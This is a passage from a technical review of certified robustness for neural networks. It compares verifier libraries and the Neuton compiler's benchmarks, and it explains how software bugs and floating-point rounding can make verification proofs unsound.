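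auto_LiRPA takes a different approach. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, generalised CROWN's backward pass from simple feed-forward networks to any network structure. The user defines a network in PyTorch, and the library works through its graph and derives the bounds, much as PyTorch derives gradients. Earlier methods needed a new derivation and new code for each architecture. The bounds are themselves differentiable, so a training program can adjust the weights to tighten them.

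IVAN is designed for incremental verification. When developers change a network slightly, for example to make it faster, IVAN reuses information from the earlier proof instead of starting again.

The table combines Singh and colleagues' comparison of libraries with the certifiers that ETH Zurich and auto_LiRPA's developers list themselves.

| | ERAN | GPUPoly | auto_LiRPA | IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
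| Intervals (IBP) | no | only as a first step | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | yes | no | no | yes |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | no | no | yes | no |
| Further methods | RefineZono, RefinePoly | none | α-CROWN, β-CROWN, cutting planes and others | none listed |

Singh and colleagues' table covers only the eight certifiers they compiled, so it leaves out most of what auto_LiRPA can do. None of the four tools runs REUSE Cert or PolyZono.

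### What it takes to add a certifier

The amount of work depends on what is being added. A new operation is fairly easy to add in auto_LiRPA. According to the library's *API Usage* page, users can pass in a dictionary of custom operators when they wrap a PyTorch model. They still have to derive sound bounds for the operation and write the array code, but the library handles the rest of the network.

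Adding a new abstract domain takes much more work. To add zonotopes to auto_LiRPA, a programmer would have to design arrays for the noise variables, write a transformer for every operation, and decide how each array lines up with layers and batches. In ERAN, the programmer would probably also have to extend ELINA's C code. GPUPoly's custom code is written for DeepPoly's bounds, so another domain would need new GPU routines. Even a small change can require editing a library's internals. Stopping backsubstitution after a few layers takes one line in ConstraintFlow, but in a library without that option, the programmer has to find and change the backsubstitution loop.

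Singh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing implementations mostly target particular network structures and hardware. This describes GPUPoly better than auto_LiRPA, which was designed for general graphs and runs wherever PyTorch does. But in 2020, Müller and colleagues found that a PyTorch version of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of their networks because the standard routines could not exploit sparsity. α,β-CROWN, which uses auto_LiRPA as its core library according to Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* page, has since handled VGG16, a much larger network.

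Programmers writing for a known certifier can also use optimisations that a general translator lacks. GPUPoly can drop the rows of stable neurons because its programmers knew that DeepPoly treats those neurons exactly. A translator that accepts any specification cannot assume this, since a user's ReLU rule might be inexact even for stable neurons. ConstraintFlow also cannot express auto_LiRPA's optimised slopes and split conditions, or ERAN's multi-neuron constraints. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that auto_LiRPA contains algorithmic optimisations outside Neuton's scope.

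## How fast and how precise are the compiled certifiers?

Singh and colleagues tested Neuton, the compiler that turns ConstraintFlow specifications into array code, by compiling eight certifiers and running them on 32 networks from ERAN's benchmark suite. Eighteen networks classify MNIST digits and 14 classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Of the 32, 18 are fully connected, 13 are convolutional and one is residual. Seventeen had standard training, eight were trained against PGD attacks, and seven were trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training.

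The certifiers ran on four cores of an Intel Xeon server with 1 TB of memory, without a GPU. Each run had a limit of 200 seconds and covered a batch of 100 images, or ten for seven of the networks.

The paper reports precision as a percentage but never defines it. Precision is presumably the share of test images that the certifier proves robust, but it is unclear whether misclassified images count. If each figure comes from a single batch, precision on the seven networks with ten images can change only in steps of about ten percentage points.

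The perturbation size also varies between networks. It is 0.00004 for CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, 0.004 for the corresponding MNIST networks, and 0.2 for one DiffAI network on MNIST. If pixels run from 0 to 1, one brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Those CIFAR-10 input sets then allow changes of only about a hundredth of a level, so they contain no 8-bit image other than the original. Averages over such different tests are useful for ranking certifiers, but they don't estimate how many images a certifier could prove robust at a perturbation size that matters in practice.

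### Precision and runtime

The table combines mean precision from the main experiment with runtimes from separate runs on ten images per network. The runtimes are geometric means, so a network that takes twice as long and one that takes half as long cancel out.

| Certifier | Mean precision | Runtime for ten images (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 23% | 0.07 |
| CROWN-IBP | not reported | 0.41 |
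| ZID | 51% | 0.59 |
| DeepZ | not reported | 1.11 |
| REUSE Cert | 53% | 1.57 |
| SkipPoly | 74% | 2.44 |
| DeepPoly | 74% | 2.75 |
| PolyZono | 74% | 4.36 |

PolyZono, which keeps a zonotope alongside DeepPoly's bounds, was exactly as precise as DeepPoly on this benchmark and slower on all 32 networks. This negative result is useful, and its designers had to write only a 35-line specification to get it.

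REUSE Cert, which caches the results of backsubstitution, was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks, but its mean precision was 21 points lower. ZID had nearly the same mean precision as REUSE Cert and took less than half as long, so there is little reason to choose REUSE Cert based on these averages.

### SkipPoly

SkipPoly and ZID are new designs. SkipPoly changes the polyhedral bounds that DeepPoly stores for a ReLU. In the example network, DeepPoly bounds r1 by h1/2 + 1, while SkipPoly immediately replaces h1 with its formula and stores (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. It does the same for r2, so backsubstitution from y reaches x1 + 2 in one round instead of two. In a deeper network, each round goes back two layers.

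Replacing an affine neuron early loses no precision because its two polyhedral bounds both equal its exact formula. SkipPoly still adds up the coefficients of each ReLU neuron before using that neuron's bounds, so it keeps the cancellations that REUSE Cert can miss.

Singh and colleagues report that SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was as fast or faster on 16. In the runs with ten images, it was faster on 20 networks, which included 17 of the 18 fully connected networks but only three of the other 14. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, SkipPoly took 92 seconds and DeepPoly took 52.

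A likely reason is that SkipPoly destroys the repeated pattern of weights in convolutional layers. It multiplies the weights by the slope of each ReLU's bound, and the slopes differ between neurons and between images. The program then has to store many different numbers.

On one large MNIST network, SkipPoly exceeded the 200-second limit, while DeepPoly finished in 70 seconds. The main experiment used the same batch size and time limit for this network, so the claim about precision on all 32 networks requires another run that did finish. The argument from exact formulas still makes that claim credible. The timeout also makes SkipPoly look faster in the table, because its mean leaves out this network. On the 31 networks that SkipPoly completed, DeepPoly's mean is about 2.5 seconds, almost the same as SkipPoly's.

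### ZID

ZID computes concrete bounds with DeepZ in the first four layers and with intervals in the later hidden layers. At the last layer, it runs DeepPoly's backsubstitution all the way to the inputs. It can do this because it records polyhedral bounds at every layer, even where it doesn't use them to compute concrete bounds.

CROWN-IBP works similarly but uses intervals for all the hidden layers. ZID adds zonotopes in the early layers, where they have few noise variables and so take little time. The later interval analysis also starts from tighter bounds as a result.

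ZID was more precise than IBP on 22 of the 32 networks. It saves the most time on large networks. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.6 seconds for ten images, while DeepPoly took 52 seconds. Singh and colleagues report that ZID was faster than DeepPoly on all 32 networks, but their table for the ten-image runs shows it crashing on the residual network. They plot CROWN-IBP's precision for each network but don't give a mean, so it is hard to judge how much of ZID's precision comes from the zonotopes.

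### How far back should DeepPoly substitute?

Singh and colleagues also compiled a family of certifiers, DeepPoly_p, that stop backsubstitution after p layers. They ran them on each network, with every p from 0 to the network's depth.

In the example network, going back one layer adds work but leaves the bound at y ≤ 4. The second step back, which reaches the inputs, lowers it to y ≤ 3.

The paper's main text discusses six of the 32 networks, one for each combination of dataset and training method. It reports that precision generally keeps improving with p on networks with standard training, but soon levels off on networks trained against PGD attacks. The appendix covers all 32 networks and concludes that the training method does not predict where precision levels off. The best precision comes at p = 0 on some networks and only at full depth on others. The appendix's conclusion is better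 supported because it is based on much more data.

Where precision stops improving at a small depth p, stopping there makes the analysis up to 139 times faster. Users don't know the right depth in advance, but they can start with a small p and repeat the analysis at greater depth only for the images that remain unproved. Any proof found at a smaller depth is valid because every DeepPoly_p is sound.

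### Comparison with hand-written libraries

The next table compares the compiled certifiers with three hand-written libraries. A speedup above 1 means Neuton's code was faster. The last column gives the number of networks on which both programs finished within 200 seconds. The averages cover only those networks.

| Certifier | Library | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
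| IBP | auto_LiRPA | 3.0 | 1.0 | 32 |
| IBP | IVAN | 2.7 | 0.60 | 31 |
| CROWN-IBP | auto_LiRPA | 1.0 | 0.62 | 32 |
| DeepZ | IVAN | 1.3 | 1.0 | 31 |
| DeepZ | ERAN | 24.7 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepPoly | auto_LiRPA | 0.73 | 0.63 | 32 |
| DeepPoly | IVAN | 7.5 | 3.4 | 24 |
| DeepPoly | ERAN | 13.3 | 12 | 17 |

Leaving out timeouts understates Neuton's advantage over IVAN and ERAN. For DeepPoly, IVAN timed out on eight networks that Neuton completed. ERAN failed to finish 15 of the 32 networks for each of its two certifiers, and Neuton finished them all. Neuton's lead over ERAN probably comes partly from batching, since ERAN analyses one image at a time.

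However, the arithmetic mean of speedups is biased towards Neuton. If one program is four times as fast as another on one network and a quarter as fast on a second, its mean speedup is 2.1, even though neither program is faster overall. The medians therefore better indicate the speedup on a typical network.

The IBP results show that the means can be misleading. Neuton was faster than auto_LiRPA and IVAN on every CIFAR-10 network but on none of the MNIST networks. auto_LiRPA and IVAN each needed at least 0.6 seconds for even the smallest CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 seconds for the smallest MNIST network. The difference looks like fixed overhead, such as loading data, and probably has little to do with how quickly the libraries compute bounds.

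auto_LiRPA is the strongest competitor for DeepPoly. Neuton was faster on nine networks, including all six whose hidden layers have 500 neurons, but on the median network it took about 1.6 times as long. Singh and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The generated code has to check the designer's stopping condition in every round of backsubstitution, and it finds out only at run time which blocks of an array contain nonzero entries.

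A third cause is probably that auto_LiRPA skips work for stable ReLUs, a shortcut that isn't safe for every certifier Neuton accepts. On two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and batch size, Neuton took about 22 seconds each. auto_LiRPA took 16 seconds on the network trained against PGD attacks but only 2.5 seconds on the one with standard training, whose perturbation size was less than a tenth as large. Smaller perturbations leave more ReLUs stable, so auto_LiRPA would have more work to skip.

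Neuton used less memory than the libraries for the more demanding certifiers. For DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA needed 1.14 times as much on average and IVAN needed 2.26 times as much. IVAN also needed 1.64 times as much for DeepZ. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, PyTorch takes up most of the memory, so the tools used similar amounts.

### How much the optimisations contribute

Neuton's two main optimisations are a sparse array format called g-BCSR and rewrite rules that replace sequences of array operations with faster equivalents. Singh and colleagues removed each optimisation in turn and ran all eight certifiers on all 32 networks (256 combinations).

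| Removed | Mean slowdown | Additional failures |
|---|---|---|
| g-BCSR | 11.1 times | 30 |
| Rewrite rules | 26.4 times | 68 |
| Both | 30.1 times | 71 |

The failures are runs that the full compiler completed but the reduced version did not, because it crashed, timed out or ran out of memory. The mean slowdowns exclude them. For example, DeepPoly without the rewrite rules failed on every convolutional and residual network, so its mean slowdown of 16 times covers only 14 fully connected networks.

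A few extreme cases also raise the means. IBP without the rewrite rules had a median slowdown of only 3.3 but a mean of 51, because its runtime on one large network rose from 0.26 to 103 seconds. Combining the paper's figures for the individual certifiers gives geometric mean slowdowns of about 4 without g-BCSR, 6.5 without the rewrite rules and 10.5 without both, which are smaller than the headline figures but still substantial.

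The version without either optimisation resembles the array code a programmer might write first. It already processes whole layers at once, so these slowdowns don't measure how much faster Neuton is than a loop over individual neurons.

The need for the optimisations is clearer from memory use. On the six representative networks, removing g-BCSR increased peak memory 8.6-fold on average, and every certifier ran out of memory on the largest network. Removing the rewrite rules increased average peak memory between 31-fold and 130-fold for the four certifiers that depend most on backsubstitution. These averages again include only the runs that finished.

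### Larger networks, GPUs and independent tests

The experiments provide good evidence that Neuton makes new certifiers easy to try. SkipPoly needs changes to only two short functions in DeepPoly's specification, and the compiler produced working code that could be timed against seven other designs.

The evidence for larger networks is much weaker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while the VGG16 classifier in the verification competition takes 150,528. DeepPoly needed 21.3 GB of memory to analyse ten CIFAR-10 images on the largest network tested. auto_LiRPA needed 24.0 GB for the same task, so the memory use is partly due to the method, but it suggests that much larger networks would be difficult to analyse.

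The tests also covered a narrow range of operations. The ZID and SkipPoly specifications have rules only for affine and ReLU layers, so the networks can't have included vision transformers or language models. A designer could write rules for some of the operations these models need, but the experiments don't indicate how fast or precise the resulting certifiers would be.

The performance of Neuton's code on GPUs is unknown. The code uses PyTorch, which supports GPUs, but working with many small blocks could waste much of a GPU's capacity. The result against auto_LiRPA might therefore be quite different on GPUs, which people usually use for large networks. The comparison also leaves out GPUPoly, which Müller and colleagues wrote for GPUs.

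All of these measurements come from Neuton's own developers. They have released the code, so others can repeat the tests, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

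## Where can the guarantee fail between the proof and the running network?

A proof applies to a deployed network only if five conditions hold. The certifier's design must be sound, its code must follow that design, and the tensor library must compute array operations correctly. The arithmetic must also keep every bound valid, and the network in use must match the one the certifier analysed. If any condition fails, the certifier may return "proved" for a false claim.

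| Condition | Evidence for it | What users still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | ProveSound's automatic proofs, up to a limit on layer width; handwritten proofs for older designs | ProveSound and its solver have no faults |
| Faithful code | For Neuton, a proof of the rule that turns sums into matrix products; for hand-written libraries, tests | The code contains no mistakes that the tests missed |
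| Correct tensor library | Tests and wide use | The library is correct for every layer size and device |
| Safe arithmetic | Proofs for certifiers that allow for rounding | For the others, rounding errors are too small to matter |
| Identical network | Very little | The weights, precision and order of operations all match |

### Faults in the software

Testing a certifier is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for a hard property. In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, but a tool that reports a proof supplies no evidence for it. If no other tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

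In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with known violations. They generated small random inputs and gave each a random label from two classes. For half of these inputs, they picked a second point near the edge of the allowed perturbation and trained the network to misclassify it. The training loss required misclassification by only a small margin, because attacks find large-margin violations more easily. Another term trained the network to resist attacks in the rest of the input set. Training on each new attack tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier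 ones, so they reused perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data.

They then attacked the finished networks, using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a second suite of attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples that the attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 networks. The other half of the inputs had no planted counterexample, so developers could not assume that every property was false.

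Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each window of neurons with its mean. Both tools rely on auto_LiRPA, whose code handled only windows that move by their own width at each step. When windows overlapped, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The developers have since fixed this.

The code applied the rule for one neuron to the wrong windows. The rule itself was correct, since a mean is an affine formula, so a soundness proof for it would not have exposed the mistake. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed it either, because they shared the faulty code.

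The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers and for all ten false properties of one tanh network. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but the cause is unknown. The benchmark exposed no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, though neither supports the transformers. No verifier reported a false proof on the 16 networks that use only ReLUs and fully connected or convolutional layers. This is limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier that runs out of time reports no result.

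The error counts in competition reports are harder to interpret. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. They list 955 such results from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer attributes some of its results to a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. SobolBox, which had two such results, estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound.

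The competition now includes some properties with known answers. One benchmark turns 100 random logical formulas into networks, half with a counterexample and half without. Another, based on Zhou and colleagues' work, has 60 properties, some with hidden counterexamples. The ACT tool also checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with the bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a fault, but passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are sound.

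A certifier can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the file that specifies it. The competition's original format had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar, strict typing and parsers for use in several programming languages.

Certifiers also rely on tensor libraries such as PyTorch, which hand much of the computation to other routines, including some written by the GPU maker. Testing a complete certifier tests this code too, but only for the layer sizes and devices the testers choose.

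### What rounding does

Computers cannot carry out the real-number arithmetic that the proofs describe. Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which have 24 significant binary digits. After each operation, the hardware rounds the result to the nearest such number. For results of ordinary size, the relative error is at most 2^−24, or about 0.00000006.

Errors this small can make a proved claim false. Consider the neuron z = y − 2·x1 added to the example network. In real arithmetic z is never negative, and α-CROWN's slopes prove exactly z ≥ 0. Now run the network in float32 with x1 = 0.5 + 2^−24 and x2 = 0.5:

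- h1 should be 1 + 2^−24, which is halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds to 1.
- h2 is exactly 2^−24.
- y should be 1 + 2^−24, which again rounds to 1.
- 2·x1 is exactly 1 + 2^−23, so z = −2^−23.

The network returns a negative number for an input that the proof covers.

The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of the additions. In float32, adding 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 is not a float32 number and rounds to 2^24. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. There are more than 34 million ways to group a sum of ten numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that the order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. On parallel hardware it can also change from one run to the next.

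### Outward rounding

A certifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. In the sum above, 2^24 + 1 becomes the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2], whose ends are neighbouring float32 numbers. Subtracting 2^24 gives [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded one, 0.

But if the certifier cancels the large numbers first, no step needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1], which is correct in real arithmetic. A network that adds from left to right still returns 0. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the running program's outputs.

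Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded intervals always contain the real-number result. The intervals also contain the floating-point result if the certifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. If the order is unknown, the intervals may not contain the floating-point result. Sorting the terms by size does not solve this problem, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard.

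However, a certifier needs only a safe bound on the result, which is easier to compute. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the float32 error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most roughly (n − 1)·2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For the sum above, this limit is about 4, so every order gives a result between about −3 and 5. Allowing for every order may therefore reduce a certifier's precision more than it increases its running time.

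Certifiers vary in their support for outward rounding. In ERAN, DeepPoly evaluates its expressions with interval arithmetic, and DeepZ widens its intervals slightly to cover rounding. GPUPoly also allows for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, but they entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU.

Jia and Rinard (2020) reviewed other certifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* and found that most ignored rounding. They also noted that MILP solvers typically use floating point and do not model real arithmetic exactly. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition can call Gurobi, one of these solvers.

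Sources disagree about whether CROWN handles rounding soundly. Szász and colleagues include it among the methods that bound the real-number output correctly despite rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that is floating-point-sound on networks of the size he tested. This excludes auto_LiRPA, the main implementation of CROWN. Murray seems more likely to be right, because auto_LiRPA uses PyTorch, whose ordinary operations round to nearest. Neuton's compiled code has the same weakness.

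### Verified networks that misbehaved

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate proofs about trained networks. They verified MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with MIPVerify, an exact verifier that uses Gurobi. They then adjusted the brightness of test images until the robustness proof barely succeeded, and searched the verified region for an image that the running network misclassified.

They tested 32 images from each dataset with five methods of computing convolutions, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of these. Each method has its own rounding errors, so the same claim can be true for one method and false for another.

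CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the adjusted ones. Its loose bounds provided a safety margin that the exact verifier lacked. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN's proof was false in practice, so loose bounds do not protect a user who accepts networks from an untrusted source.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) also designed a network to mislead verifiers, but theirs exploits rounding errors in the verifier's optimiser. When Szász and colleagues tried this network on a range of tools, it misled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly but not DeepPoly. Since RefinePoly adds an optimiser to DeepPoly, the step meant to improve precision made the tool unsound.

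Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on how they are run. One classified 98.11 per cent of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had the same two accuracies on a single GPU, depending on whether it received ten images at a time or one.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten failed on the network whose behaviour depends on precision, and on the hardest of the three networks whose behaviour depends on the order of addition. ERAN's certifiers were among those that failed, because they round outward but do not account for where the network will run. However, none of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest network's hidden behaviour. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such networks, so the result matters mainly when the supplier might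 be malicious.

The certifier may also analyse a slightly different network from the one it was given. Jia and Rinard note that verifiers often merge ReLUs that are always active into the next layer. This is exact for real numbers, but the merged calculation rounds differently from the original. Developers can introduce larger differences if they prune the network or reduce its precision after the proof to make it faster, and the new version then needs a new proof.

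### When the margin is large enough

The usual defence is that rounding errors are much smaller than the margin the certifier has proved. Suppose the certifier proves that the correct class leads by at least m throughout the input set, and that rounding changes the network's computed margin by at most E at every input there. The prediction is then safe if m > E. If the certifier does not round outward, its own rounding error must be added to E.

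In the example network, E for z is less than one millionth. A proof that z ≥ 0 therefore guarantees that z stays above −0.001 in float32, but not that it stays at or above 0.

Murray tested this defence on a Lipschitz-based certifier by Tobler and colleagues. It certifies an input x at radius ε if, for every competing class j,

m_j(x) > L_j·ε,

where m_j(x) is the lead over class j and L_j is the fastest rate at which that lead can change. Tobler and colleagues proved the certifier's code correct, and it computes with exact fractions. But it treats the network as a function on real numbers.

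On three normally trained float32 networks, Murray searched around every certified test image for another image that the network classified differently. He found none at the standard radii (0.141 to 0.3). False certificates existed around specially chosen points, but only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, these radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

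He then altered the networks so that very large values cancelled inside them. In real arithmetic this changed almost nothing, and accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the rounding errors on MNIST grew about a million times. At the standard radii, at least 24 certificates on MNIST were false, along with 204 on Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images) and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images certified.

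The defence therefore holds for networks that have moderate internal values, run in float32 or higher precision, and have proved margins that are not close to zero. A certifier that models only real arithmetic does not check these conditions.

Competition results also suggest that rounding affects few ordinary proofs. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. With this tolerance, the number of accepted proofs fell from 926 to 908 for CORA and from 1,382 to 1,370 for NeuralSAT, but stayed at 1,493 for α,β-CROWN. The lost proofs presumably conflicted with newly accepted counterexamples.

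A property that is true as written can also become false once a tolerance relaxes it. In 2026, the organisers therefore required counterexamples to meet the input conditions exactly. A tool still received points if its counterexample's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers computed the outputs with one fixed version of the software on a CPU, and they acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently elsewhere.

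### The price of safe arithmetic

One simple precaution is to require a minimum margin, or to verify a slightly larger input set than needed. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing if the threshold is a guess, because a network's designer can scale its scores and rounding errors as they like. The user has to calculate E for the specific network.

Murray's certifier bounds the rounding error across the whole ball of radius ε, and certifies an input only if the lead is large enough to cover both this error and L_j·ε. It must also show that no value becomes too large for the number format. A Lipschitz bound on the floating-point network would not work, because rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

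This certifier takes milliseconds per image on a CPU and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. Allowing for rounding reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. But the theory covers only feed-forward networks with activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh.

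Allowing for rounding weakened GPUPoly much more. In float32, the released version certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image networks, because its allowance for rounding was larger than most of the margins. A certifier can therefore be sound in floating-point arithmetic and still be of little use. The comparison may favour Murray's method, since several of the networks came from research on Lipschitz-based certification.

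Exact verifiers could use a MILP solver that works with fractions, but Jia and Rinard expect this to be too slow. The result would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they know of no deep learning library that provides it. A solver with outward rounding would be faster, but its proofs would be valid only for a particular way of running the network. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

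Another option is to remove rounding errors from the network. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s0 and every weight is a multiple of s1. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s0·s1. If the computed sum is off by less than half of s0·s1, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. However, the designer must train a network with such coarse values, and that network may be hard to verify for other reasons. The binarised traffic-sign networks, an extreme case of this approach, are an example.

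### Proofs for an independent checker

A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the proof would list the splits on h1 and h2 and the inequalities that settle each of the three cases. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input square and that each calculation is right.

The checker doesn't depend on how the verifier found the splits, slopes or multipliers, so a fault in the search, the GPU code or Gurobi cannot make a correct checker accept a false proof. The checker can also use exact fractions, since it only has to repeat the successful calculations. However, it still has to interpret the network correctly. If its developers made the same mistake about average pooling as auto_LiRPA's developers, it would accept the same false bounds.

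Proofs can also be very long, because the number of cases can grow exponentially. Unless the checker models rounding in the network, even a checked proof applies only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic.

In 2022, Isac and colleagues developed a verifier that produces proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach works only with a specific verifier, so it cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, and describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

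### Machine-checked certifiers

Proof assistants, such as Rocq and Lean, are programs that check every step of a formal proof. They can check theorems about a certifier's mathematics and its code. Murray formalised his theory of rounding errors in Rocq, and the only axioms he added are standard facts about matrix norms. He developed the formal proofs with AI tools and reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. Because Rocq checks the proofs, the main remaining risk is that a statement does not mean what he intended.

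Murray ran his experiments with a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier's code, but their theorem doesn't cover rounding in the network. A certifier that closes both gaps would need verified code and a theorem about floating-point networks.

Some of the components a verified certifier would need now exist in Lean. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks and cites TensorLib, a verified tensor library. *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified floating-point arithmetic. But the leading certifiers depend on PyTorch and fast GPU routines, so moving one to verified libraries would mean rewriting much of it and would probably slow it down.
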